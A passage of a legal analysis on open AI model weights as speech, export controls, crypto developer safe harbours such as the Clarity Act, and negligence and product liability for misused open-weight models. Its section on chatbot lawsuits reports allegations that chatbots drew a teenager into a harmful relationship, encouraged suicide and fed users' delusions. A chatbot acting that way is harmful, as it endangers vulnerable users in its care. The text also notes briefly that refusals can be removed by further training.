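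Under her test, the answer could vary from one release to the next. A university that published weights so other scientists could examine them would have a good claim that it was communicating, while a company that released the same file for businesses to build chatbots would have a weaker one. This is awkward for a government worried about misuse, because a criminal could do equal harm with either copy.

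The case against protecting model weights is stronger if judges ask whether the weights are themselves speech than if they ask how a ban would affect people who use them to speak. Even a judge who decides that weights are speech would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule based on what a model can do.

### Weights and outputs

A ruling on whether a model's outputs are protected speech would not settle whether its weights are. Outputs resemble ordinary speech much more closely than weights do, because they are usually text or images that people read or look at. But perhaps no human meant to say what the model produced. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that outputs are therefore not the speech of the company that made the model, while Volokh and his co-authors put more emphasis on the user's rights.

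Judges have only begun to consider whether an AI model's output is speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, said she was not prepared, at that early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. *Vartuli* suggests that the answer may depend on how the output is used. A model's recommendation to sell shares looks like advice if the user thinks it over, but no person receives an idea if the model sends the order straight to a broker's computer.

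The two questions can also have different answers for the same model. A fraudulent email has no protection, whoever or whatever wrote it, but that does not mean a government may ban the model that produced it. A judge could also protect a model's essays and still let the government restrict the release of its weights because the model can break into computers.

### Export controls on weights

The US government has tried to control the export of weights only once, and it exempted published weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that only the largest developers could reach. The department said the benefits of openly published models outweighed their risks for the time being.

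The exemption followed a general principle of US export law, which mostly does not restrict published technology and software. The government had denied encryption code that treatment in the 1990s, which is why Bernstein and Junger had export controls to challenge. The exemption also made the 2025 rule easier to defend, because a company that sends secret weights to a foreign data centre is not publishing them. The odd result was that a developer needed a licence to send a powerful model to one foreign customer but not to release it to the whole world.

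In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it. No later export rule appears to require a licence for publishing weights.

A president might try to use IEEPA instead, for instance to stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model. The developer's lawyers would then argue that weights are informational materials, which IEEPA exempts. The exemption covers any format, but weights are not much like the films and artworks that Congress listed. If the president lost that argument, he would need another statute. The Commerce Department's export controls now rest mainly on a 2018 law to which the IEEPA exemption does not apply.

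Nobel and colleagues point out that earlier governments tried to restrict only narrow categories of code, such as strong encryption and DVD decryption, while some recent proposals would in practice prevent the open release of the most powerful AI models. They cite a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have imposed safety duties developers cannot perform once others have copies of the weights.

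If weights are speech, a law requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint, which would make it easier to challenge than a law that imposed penalties after publication. The licensing scheme would need clear criteria, a deadline for decisions and court review, all of which Fletcher found missing from the encryption rules. Officials would also need evidence that the law would reduce the danger. That would be hard to produce if people could already download an equally capable model from abroad, although Corley lost even though DeCSS was already widely available.

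## Have lawmakers or prosecutors given software authors a safe harbour?

As of December 2026, no US statute gives software authors a safe harbour from money transmission law. A safe harbour is a rule that shields a defined group from liability if they meet stated conditions. A bill that would have created one failed in the Senate in September. The Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to pursue well-meaning developers, but it can change that policy at any time, and it still plans to retry Roman Storm.

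### What the bill would protect

Senators Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate in January 2026. The bill would protect developers who cannot move users' money on their own, which it calls "non-controlling". It covers people and businesses that create or publish software to help build or maintain a blockchain or a service connected with one. To qualify, they must have, "in the regular course of operations", neither the legal right nor the "unilateral and independent ability to control, initiate upon demand, or effectuate transactions" in users' assets without a third party's approval, consent or direction.

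Under the bill, these developers would not count as money transmitters under either the registration law or section 1960. That would settle the dispute over whether a transmitter must control the money, largely in the defence's favour. The bill would also block any new, substantially similar registration requirement for publishing software, supplying tools that let customers hold their own assets, or supporting a blockchain service's infrastructure.

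The bill deals only with money transmission, so laundering money, breaking sanctions and defrauding users would remain crimes, as would conspiring to do any of these. Securities brokers would keep their duties as brokers. But the January version would have exempted non-controlling developers from all three branches of section 1960, including the one that punishes knowingly moving criminal funds.

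Prosecutors objected, and in May senators added an exception to the version in the Clarity Act, the broader cryptocurrency bill that had absorbed this one. The July text of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* kept the exception, under which the criminal-funds branch still applies to anyone who acts "with the specific intent to transfer, on behalf of another person, funds" that they know come from a crime or will support one.

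It is unclear how the exception would apply to someone like Storm. Prosecutors could argue that he ran a service for transferring other people's ether and knew some of it was stolen. His lawyers could reply that he never aimed to transfer the stolen ether in particular. The defence reading is more natural, because the criminal-funds branch already requires knowledge, and the words "specific intent" would add very little if knowledge were enough. Even if the exception applied, it would only restore the existing law, and judges would still have to decide whether someone who doesn't control the money transmits it.

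The July text would have done little for Storm. Its section on securities law covered conduct before and after enactment, but its section on money transmission had no such clause. Under a general federal statute, changing a criminal law does not cancel liability for earlier conduct unless Congress expressly says so. His lawyers could have argued that the bill merely clarified what section 1960 had always meant, but that would not have helped him at the retrial, which concerns laundering and sanctions.

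### Tornado Cash under the definition

The pools are the easiest part to classify because nobody has controlled them since 2020, which would make their developers non-controlling. Before then, the developers could replace the component that checks withdrawal proofs, so in principle they could have approved a false withdrawal. That looks like control, though they might have argued that they would never have done it in the regular course of operations.

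Running the front end would probably not disqualify its operator from the protection either. The front end prepares a deposit, but the user's own wallet has to approve it. The operator can turn a user away, as the founders did with sanctioned addresses, but the user can reach the pools by another route. A corrupted front end can steal deposits, but theft is not part of the regular course of operations.

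Relayers are harder to classify. They submit withdrawals, which could count as "effectuating" transactions, but they cannot act without the user's direction, because each withdrawal needs the user's proof, which also fixes the destination. Their difficulty is with the other half of the definition, since someone who merely runs relayer software has not created or published it and may not be a developer or provider at all. The founders, who built the relayer system, would have a better claim, because the relayer list gives nobody the power to move a deposit.

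Storm would therefore probably pass the control test, but the bill's wording leaves some doubt about how far it would protect him. It protects people from new registration duties "solely on the basis of" activities such as publishing software. As drafted, that limit seems to apply only to the new duties, so a developer without control could never be a money transmitter, however much they advertised or earned. In an August 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the Blockchain Association, an industry group, described the exemption more narrowly, as protecting developers from being classed as transmitters merely because they write software or do the other listed things. Another clause gives this reading some support by preserving liability for conduct outside the exemption. Under that reading, prosecutors could argue that Storm's marketing and his work on the relayer list went beyond what the bill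 protects.

The founders of Samourai Wallet would probably pass the control test too, since each user signed their own part of every transaction. Their invitations to hackers could still have exposed them to laundering charges.

The definition also has a gap where people share control. Suppose five founders of a lending protocol each hold a key, and any three of them can move users' money. If one company employs them all, the company has control, but if they are independent, each can truthfully say that they cannot move the money alone. A September revision of the Clarity Act contained a test for people who "act in concert" to control a protocol, according to The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026). But that test was for trading protocols and would not obviously have closed the gap in the money transmission section.

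### The case for the bill

Coin Center has sought this protection since 2016, and members of the House introduced the first version in 2018. Coin Center's *The BRCA is ready to become law* recounts how the bill has narrowed. The original would have stopped non-controlling developers from being classed as any kind of "financial institution" under the Bank Secrecy Act. Critics pointed out that some financial institutions, such as securities brokers, have customers and legal duties even when someone else holds the assets. Coin Center accepted the point, and later versions covered only money transmission.

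Coin Center argues that the bill would turn the core of FinCEN's 2019 guidance into law. This is true for wallets, but the bill would also apply a control test to mixers and other decentralised applications, which FinCEN did not do.

Supporters of a safe harbour have a good practical argument. A money transmitter has to identify customers and report suspicious payments, and a developer who writes an immutable contract cannot do either. A developer who runs no service can therefore comply only by not publishing the code.

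Wyden urged Senate leaders in July to keep the provision. In his letter, quoted in The Block's *Sen. Wyden urges Senate leaders to preserve contested blockchain developer protections* (2026), he wrote that developers "found to be transferring or using funds originating from illicit activity" would get no protection. That overstates the exception, which applies only to people who know where the money came from and specifically intend to transfer it.

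Bitcoin Magazine's *Crypto Industry Heavyweights Urge Senate to Pass Clarity Act With Developer Protections* reports that more than 60 cryptocurrency executives, including those of Coinbase and Uniswap, told Senate leaders in June that they would not support the Clarity Act without the provision protecting developers. Coin Center had reason to want that commitment made publicly. After a committee approved the bill in May, it worried in *The BRCA survived Clarity's markup. Do not give it up now* that some in the industry might give up the provision to get the rest of the bill. Exchanges such as Coinbase hold customers' money, so they would gain much from the Clarity Act even without this provision.

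### The case against it

The Fraternal Order of Police (2026), a police union, declared its "strong opposition" to the bill in April, before senators added the exception for criminal funds. The exception did not satisfy the National District Attorneys Association (2026), which represents local prosecutors. It wrote in May that the bill would still excuse mixers from registering and would stop regulators from requiring them to register later. In its view, the bill exempted the services most deeply involved in cryptocurrency crime.

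In June the leaders of four police and prosecutors' associations sent their objections to the Justice Department and the White House. In *Law Enforcement Perspectives on Section 604 of the CLARITY Act*, Bunn, Nail and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were worried about businesses that help move money but would no longer have to watch for suspicious activity. They did not object to people who "merely write or publish software code".

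Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, made a similar complaint. CryptoSlate's *CLARITY Act moves to a fight between cops and coders* quotes her as saying that the bill would make it harder "to prosecute criminals for knowingly transmitting illicit funds". She proposed an amendment that, according to Coin Center, would have gutted the provision, but the committee did not consider it.

The opponents are right that control of the money is an incomplete test. A company could run the only convenient website for a mixer, advertise it and earn millions from it without being able to move any deposits, yet it could still ask visitors who they are. Another part of the July bill would have addressed such companies by requiring the Treasury to publish guidance on sanctions and money laundering for front ends that Americans own or operate, according to the U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital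 Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026). But guidance is weaker than a registration requirement, and it would have left the exemption in place.

The district attorneys' claim that the provision would "severely impede" tracing is less convincing. The blockchain would remain public, and investigators get no reports from an immutable pool under present law either. Prosecutors would instead lose leverage over the people around the pool. The Blockchain Association exaggerated in the other direction when it wrote that nothing in the bill exempts mixers from any law. A non-custodial mixer's developers would be exempt from registering, which is the purpose of the provision. The association also assured senators that anyone who runs an unlicensed money transmitting business could still go to prison, but the bill would change who counts as running one.

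Police opposition weakened over the summer. The Fraternal Order of Police went from opposing the bill to supporting it on 24 July after reviewing the revised wording, according to Paul Hastings' *Senate Releases Updated Clarity Act Text*. Several other police groups also backed the bill, and the Major County Sheriffs of America became neutral. The National Sheriffs' Association still opposed it and wanted Congress to regulate everyone who earns revenue from the digital asset market. That proposal is too broad, since it could cover a company that only rents servers to an exchange.

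### The Senate vote

On 15 September 2026 the Clarity Act failed its first procedural vote in the Senate by 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed to advance. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that all Democrats and four Republicans opposed it. Wyden did not vote for the bill, although he had sponsored its protection for developers.

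The vote was a poor measure of support for a safe harbour, because the bill was over 600 pages long and much of the argument was about President Trump's cryptocurrency businesses. In July he had accepted a rule against officials issuing or sponsoring digital assets, but it would have expired in January 2029, and the Justice Department, not the states, would have enforced it. Democrats thought the rule too weak. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) notes that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, whose name was on part of the bill, refused to support the bill without an effective ethics provision.

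Opponents also thought the bill was too lenient on the industry in general. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that they objected to giving most of the oversight to the CFTC, which is much smaller than the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Nobody has revived the bill yet. EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026) reported on 1 December that two House Democrats had raised the possibility of a new version in 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce the bill.

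The same deadline applies to a separate House bill, the Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act, which members of both parties introduced in 2026. It would amend section 1960 so that the crime covers only businesses that control their customers' money. This is simpler than exempting a class of developers, because prosecutors would have to prove control in every case and nobody would need to show that they met the definition of a developer. The bill would not change the separate duty to register with FinCEN.

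### What the Justice Department has promised

On 7 April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, set the Justice Department's policy in a memo to prosecutors titled *Ending Regulation by Prosecution*. He told them to stop pursuing exchanges, mixers and wallets for what their users do, or for breaking regulations unwittingly. He also told them not to bring charges under the licensing and registration branches of section 1960 unless the defendant knew of the requirement and wilfully ignored it. That instruction did not cover the criminal-funds branch.

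Storm's prosecutors followed the memo to the letter when they dropped the registration allegation and kept the rest.

On 21 August 2025, two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, went further. He told an industry audience in Wyoming that merely writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime. He also said the department would not approve new charges under the criminal-funds branch against a third party if the software was truly decentralised, only automated transactions between users, and gave the third party no custody or control of users' assets. Other charges remained possible where there was criminal intent.

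Galeotti spoke only of new charges, though Storm's supporters could fairly ask why his conviction should stand if the department would not bring the same charge today. On the merits, prosecutors say that Storm's business was not truly decentralised and that he meant to help criminals. The two charges they want to retry both require proof of intent. By June, Blanche was acting attorney general and the department was still pursuing the case.

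The Storm case shows that a developer can infer little from the two statements. Storm and the government disagree about whether he had "ill intent" and whether the software was "truly decentralised", and under the policy prosecutors decide both questions first.

A developer could not enforce the policy in court either. Congress defines federal crimes, and judges interpret the statutes for themselves. The department's internal instructions create no rights for defendants, and in *United States v. Caceres* (1979) the Supreme Court let prosecutors use evidence that tax agents had gathered in breach of their agency's rules. Judges sometimes excuse a defendant who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that his conduct was legal, but a speech with so many conditions would be a weak basis for that defence.

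A new attorney general can withdraw the policy without asking Congress or the public. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so an administration that takes office in January 2029 could prosecute a developer for something he did in 2026.

The policy can make it harder to get a binding answer. The judge who dismissed Michael Lewellen's suit over his crowdfunding software cited the Blanche memo in doing so.

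### FinCEN's withdrawn rule

FinCEN has also retreated, though on a different question. In October 2023 it proposed to treat mixing that involved foreign countries as a "primary money laundering concern". The proposal would have required banks and exchanges to report any cryptocurrency transfer they knew or suspected had involved such mixing. It defined mixing broadly enough to include splitting up a payment or using an address only once, which many people do for ordinary privacy.

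It has since withdrawn the proposal. Lawful users of mixers will therefore not be reported automatically, and exchanges may be more willing to accept their money. But the rule would have imposed duties on financial institutions, not on authors, so its withdrawal does not affect whether a mixer's developer is a money transmitter. A later administration could propose it again.

### The European exemption

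The European Union has something closer to a statutory exemption, but it is vague. Its main cryptocurrency law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation of 2023, requires companies that provide services such as exchange or custody to get a licence. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary" should fall outside the law, but the law can apply when only part of a service is decentralised.

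The regulation does not define "fully decentralised". Judges can use a recital to interpret the articles but not to override them. An immutable pool with no website or paid relayers has the best claim to the exemption. Tornado Cash as a whole has a weaker claim, because regulators could treat the relayers or the people behind the website as intermediaries.

European lawmakers have been stricter about anonymity. From July 2027, another regulation will ban licensed cryptocurrency companies from offering accounts that conceal transactions or handling coins designed for anonymity. Neither regulation shields an author from national criminal law. Even if Tornado Cash had needed no European licence, that would not have given Alexey Pertsev a defence to the Dutch charge of money laundering.

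## Who pays when an openly released AI model is misused?

Usually the victim pays. The criminal often has no money or escapes, and no company is known to have paid damages because a stranger misused model weights it had published. That could change. In July 2026, three Tennessee teenagers added Stability AI, which publishes the weights of an image generator, to a lawsuit over sexual images that someone had made of them. In the United States, claims like theirs will depend largely on negligence law. The European Union is about to apply new product liability rules to software.

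### How far the mixer cases apply

Nobody can own an immutable Tornado Cash pool or keep anyone out of it, which is why OFAC could not sanction the pools. AI developers, by contrast, usually release model weights under a licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, forbids certain harmful uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. A developer cannot make a criminal's copy stop working but can sue someone who breaks the licence terms, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects numbers produced by an automated process. A right to sue is still more control than anyone has over the pools, so a judge would be more likely to treat weights as property. Treating them as property matters for sanctions but does little to help victims, because owning something doesn't make a person liable for what others do with it.

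Storm's conviction rests on a statute about money transmitting businesses, and Polymarket paid its fine for offering trades without registering. No comparable US statute covers AI models. Developers need no licence to publish a model, and no general law makes it a crime to keep supplying it while knowing some users are criminals. Prosecutors would have to show that the developer aided or agreed to a particular crime, which is much harder.

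The comparison holds best for control after release, which a company permanently gives up when it posts its model's weights. Ketan Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the company may also release abilities it does not know about, because a little further training or extra software can make a model much better at a task. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, but he writes that they have not yet succeeded.

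Storm and Pertsev could watch stolen ether arrive on a public ledger. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines cannot observe misuse this way, and usually knows only that some users will be criminals. After *Taamneh* and *Cox*, such general knowledge is not enough to make a company liable for its users' wrongs. But a developer can learn a lot before release by testing the model. Pertsev's lawyer can object that Pertsev learned of the Ronin theft long after anyone could change the pools. A developer cannot make that objection if its own tests showed, before it published the weights, that the model could write working malware.

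Developers who release model weights for free earn nothing from a download, but they may profit indirectly by selling hosting or support, or by weakening a rival that charges for its model. As with Storm's tokens, those profits don't depend on whether users are honest, so they are poor evidence that the developer wanted criminals to use the model. Income matters more in product liability law, which generally covers only commercial suppliers.

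AI developers have more relevant design choices than mixer authors. A mixer's author has few ways to hamper thieves without hampering everyone else, while a model's developer decides what goes into the training data, which requests the model should refuse, what dangers to test for and whether to publish the weights at all. A victim's lawyer can criticise each of these decisions. But the developer can blame later changes to the weights, a defence that mixer authors lack.

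### Bryan Choi's case against immunity

Open-source programmers have rarely had to pay for harm that their code caused. Many contributors are anonymous volunteers, and their licences almost always disclaim liability. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work* says that AI is not exempt from liability. It describes how some people assumed otherwise during the 2024 debate over California's vetoed AI safety bill, thinking that AI was exempt as software unless lawmakers decided to change that.

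In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, the law professor Bryan Choi (2026) argues that developers who give a model away should still be liable for injuries they carelessly cause. American courts once exempted charities from this kind of liability, but most states abandoned that rule in the twentieth century. Choi considers the supposed immunity of open-source AI a version of the same discredited idea. A free model may do a great deal of good, but that does not justify making an injured stranger bear the cost of the developer's carelessness.

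In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) also compares donated code with donated food and blood. Common-law judges did not treat giving tainted food away, rather than selling it, as an excuse. Legislatures later added limited safe harbours. A federal law of 1996, for example, protects people who donate food to charities in good faith, unless they were grossly negligent or meant to cause harm. On this model, lawmakers could protect people who donate code while leaving the most careless of them liable.

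Tainted food harms the person who eats it, whereas a criminal usually uses a model to harm somebody else. If anything, this difference strengthens Choi's argument, because the person who downloads a model accepts the disclaimer in its licence but the victim of a cyberattack does not. Volunteer developers are a harder case, since they cannot afford insurance or a safety team. Negligence law makes some allowance for them, because a small model with modest abilities creates little risk and so requires few precautions.

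### Duty and careless release

American law generally requires anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan argues that this duty applies to companies that release foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, even when the models are free.

Judges sometimes decide as a matter of policy that there is no duty. For example, car dealers don't have to check that their customers have valid driving licences. AI developers would ask for a similar ruling. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that only specific applications should give rise to liability, not the models underneath them. Ramakrishnan rejects this, but he accepts that judges may have to limit the duty, because nobody could foresee or insure against every misuse of a general-purpose model. He imagines a model that teaches programming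 so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. It would be strange to hold the developer liable for making a model that teaches well.

Nobel and colleagues note that courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scam written with AI may therefore have no claim against the developer, while someone physically injured with the same model's help might have one.

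If the developer had a duty, the claimant must show that the developer fell short of it. Judges often explain this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which it is careless to omit a precaution if B < P × L. B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the harm, and P is how much the precaution would reduce the chance of that harm. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million to remove instructions for sabotaging power stations from its training data, and this would cut the chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point. P × L is then $5 million, so skipping the precaution would be careless. But if saboteurs could easily download a similar model elsewhere, the precaution might cut the chance by only a tenth of a point. P × L would then be $500,000, and skipping the precaution would be reasonable.

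Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, and jurors rarely see such a calculation. But the formula shows why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability. Open weights benefit many people who never pay the developer, including outside researchers. A developer that had to pay for all of a model's harms, but could not charge for all of its benefits, might withhold a model that would do more good than harm. Under negligence, jurors can consider those benefits.

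Claimants can reply that developers have more options than publishing everything or nothing. Some give the weights to vetted researchers and offer everyone else a hosted version. Others let operators of critical infrastructure use a new model first, so they can fix weaknesses in their systems before criminals find them. As these arrangements become more common, developers will find it harder to argue that an unrestricted release was the only reasonable way to provide the benefits.

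### Are free weights a defective product?

Product liability can help victims because they do not always have to prove carelessness. But *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that American courts have typically treated software as a service. Some recent rulings have classed apps as products. Even if a model is a product, the law covers only commercial sellers and distributors. Ramakrishnan thinks a company that publishes weights to promote the rest of its business might qualify, while one with no commercial motive almost certainly would not.

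Judges could extend product liability law to all free releases. But everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects, so a hobbyist who built the weights into a free app could then owe as much as the company that trained the model.

Claimants would also find it hard to show that a misused model is defective. A knife isn't defective just because it cuts, and a model that writes malware may be doing what any good programming model can do. But California has a test that favours claimants. Once they show that a product's design was a substantial factor in their injury, the manufacturer loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how likely and serious the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible and affordable.

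Ramakrishnan thinks this test is a poor fit for AI. Training is an automated search, so developers discover a model's weights more than they design them. A victim's real complaint may be that the company tested the model too little, and turning that into a question about alternative designs would only confuse jurors.

Eugene Volokh worries about leaving such judgements to juries. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *“Large Libel Models” Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, which concerns chatbots that invent damaging claims about people, he warns that jurors may wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible, and are unlikely to be good at telling strong expert evidence from weak. He adds that developers would have to pay lawyers even when they won, and might be unable to get insurance. A company as rich as OpenAI could cope, but a new competitor might not.

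Volokh answers much of this himself, noting that juries already judge the designs of other complicated products and that lawmakers do not exempt driverless cars from liability to encourage innovation. He suggests there might be a case for protecting developers from claims over damaged reputations while leaving them liable for injuries to people and property. But his concern about small companies is serious for open weights, because a publisher that gives its model away cannot pass the cost of insurance on to its users.

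### Causation and the criminal's part

The claimant must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, and open release makes this difficult. A company that hosts a model can keep records of what its users asked for, but if a criminal runs a downloaded copy, the victim may never find out which model was involved.

Even when the victim knows, the developer can argue that its carelessness made no difference. If it released a model without training it to refuse requests for malware, for example, a criminal could have removed those refusals anyway with a little further training. The victim would do better to challenge a choice that is harder to undo, such as what training data to use or whether to publish the weights.

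Judges sometimes require less proof of causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors mistakenly told a woman to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Nobody could prove that the extra dose had caused it. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that when an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, jurors may infer that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency in AI cases. The inference would be weaker if the criminal could have downloaded an equally capable model from someone else.

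Developers will also say that the criminal, not the release, caused the harm. A third party's deliberate crime often does break the chain of responsibility, but not where the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the widow of a man killed by mailed anthrax sued the federal government for letting someone take the anthrax from a laboratory. Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory has a duty to guard against theft and criminal use of such a substance. A claimant could compare a very dangerous model to the anthrax, but the comparison has limits because millions of people have a lawful use for a capable model and hardly anyone has one for anthrax.

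Nobel and colleagues describe another argument for developers. A company that has given up control of its model can argue that the law should not blame it for failing to add safeguards that nobody can remove, because no such safeguards are possible. A similar argument failed for Pertsev in the Netherlands, and an American jury could likewise blame a developer for choosing to release a model it knew it could not secure.

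These rules may favour developers who release a model but disclose little about its safety. Nobel and colleagues argue that a company that publishes its safety tests, system prompts and records of failures gives claimants evidence to use against it, while a company that posts only raw weights leaves less evidence and has better defences, even though its decision is the hardest to reverse. They want lawmakers to penalise the reckless release of high-risk components and protect developers who disclose safety information. Ramakrishnan makes a related argument for negligence. Open release hides evidence of causation under any liability rule, but only negligence allows jurors to also hold the choice of a riskier release against the developer.

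### Suits over hosted chatbots

Most AI injury suits so far concern chatbots that companies run on their own servers. The first major ruling came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother brought after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that a chatbot on the Character.AI app had drawn him into a harmful relationship. Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

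Conway also let claims proceed against Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app. Google's position is closer to that of a company that publishes weights, because Google did not run the chatbot. But the mother alleged that Google had worked closely with Character Technologies, whereas a company that publishes free weights may never have heard of the developers who build apps on them.

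In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges.

OpenAI faces similar claims. A teenager's parents sued it in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. OpenAI replied that he had a history of mental illness. Claimants filed seven more suits on a single day that November. In December a woman's executor alleged that her son had killed her because ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring against him. In April 2026 the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* reported a suit alleging that GPT-4o fed a user's delusions and enabled him to make threats.

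These cases could establish that AI models are products, which would also help people suing publishers of open weights. They are less useful for misuse claims, because the claimants mostly blame the chatbot's own behaviour in conversations that the company could have monitored. When a criminal misuses open weights, the model does what he asks, and the developer can't see it happening.

### Suits against a publisher of weights

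At least two groups have sued Stability AI over what other people could do with its Stable Diffusion image models. In the earlier case, artists alleged that the company had encouraged copyright infringement by distributing a model trained on their work. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reports that the judge let this claim proceed because comments by Stability's chief executive could plausibly show intent to induce infringement. The judge compared the case to *Grokster*. Copyright holders can still sue for inducement after *Cox*.

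The Tennessee teenagers' suit is a more direct test of who pays for misuse. Their original *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in California in March, named only xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now called SpaceXAI. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that the teenagers added Stability because the app on the offender's phone allegedly relied on its image tools. Their claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance. They are also suing under federal laws that let victims of child sexual exploitation and trafficking seek damages.

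Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing the teenagers, says Stability trained early models on a dataset known to contain child sexual abuse material. Nobel and colleagues confirm that investigators found thousands of such images in a widely used open dataset. In 2022 Stability said it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2 of its model. Some users called this censorship, and version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. The suit alleges that Stability then removed the restrictions to win users back. Stability denies neglecting safety and says it has "implemented robust safeguards".

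If the teenagers can prove this, they have a good answer to Volokh's worry about jurors who imagine impossible designs, because Stability had already released a safer design. Researchers also found that a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual content than version 2. But Stability may have dropped the filter to serve adults who wanted lawful images, which would not show that it welcomed abuse. The teenagers must also show which version the app used, and that the app's makers could not easily have restored the missing ability by training the model further.

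Stability might invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. In July 2026 a judge in the same federal district relied on it to dismiss a suit against Apple over abuse images stored in iCloud. The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit* reports that the claimants had sought as much as $32.8 billion. The judge reasoned that their claims amounted to blaming Apple for failing to remove content its users had created. This defence fits Stability less well, because its model allegedly helped to create the images. No ruling on the claims against Stability is known yet.

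### The European rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date and expressly includes software and AI systems. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of data they do not use for work. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, judges must presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely.

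The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts weights for other researchers would probably qualify. A company would not qualify if it charged for the weights or took users' personal data in exchange, unless it used the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. The exemption is less clear for a company that gives weights away to attract customers to a paid service. If a business builds exempt software into its own product, victims can claim against that business.

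When a defect and a third party's act both contribute to the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. This rule greatly helps victims of misuse, but they must first persuade a judge that criminals' ability to use a model makes it defective.

The EU AI Act does not itself give victims a right to damages. It requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, but exempts those who publish their weights and other key information under a free and open-source licence. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce serious risks even if they release the weights for free. The Act's recitals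 say that a developer who charges for a model, or for technical support, should not benefit from the open-source exceptions.

A breach of the Act could help a victim prove a defect under the directive. Judges must presume that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Developers may dispute whether the Act's duties for general-purpose models are such rules.

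### American statutes and bills

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the weights are open. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must report serious incidents to the state. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

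Neither law makes a developer compensate victims, but both may affect negligence cases. The California legislature declared that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. If a developer ignored its own published plan, a victim could also point that out. Another California law prevents defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously, but it does not prevent a developer from blaming the criminal who misused the system.

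The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would go much further by applying product liability to AI developers nationwide. Mondaq's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies* explains that, under the bill, people could sue over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about a product. They could also sue businesses that deploy an AI system and misuse it. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

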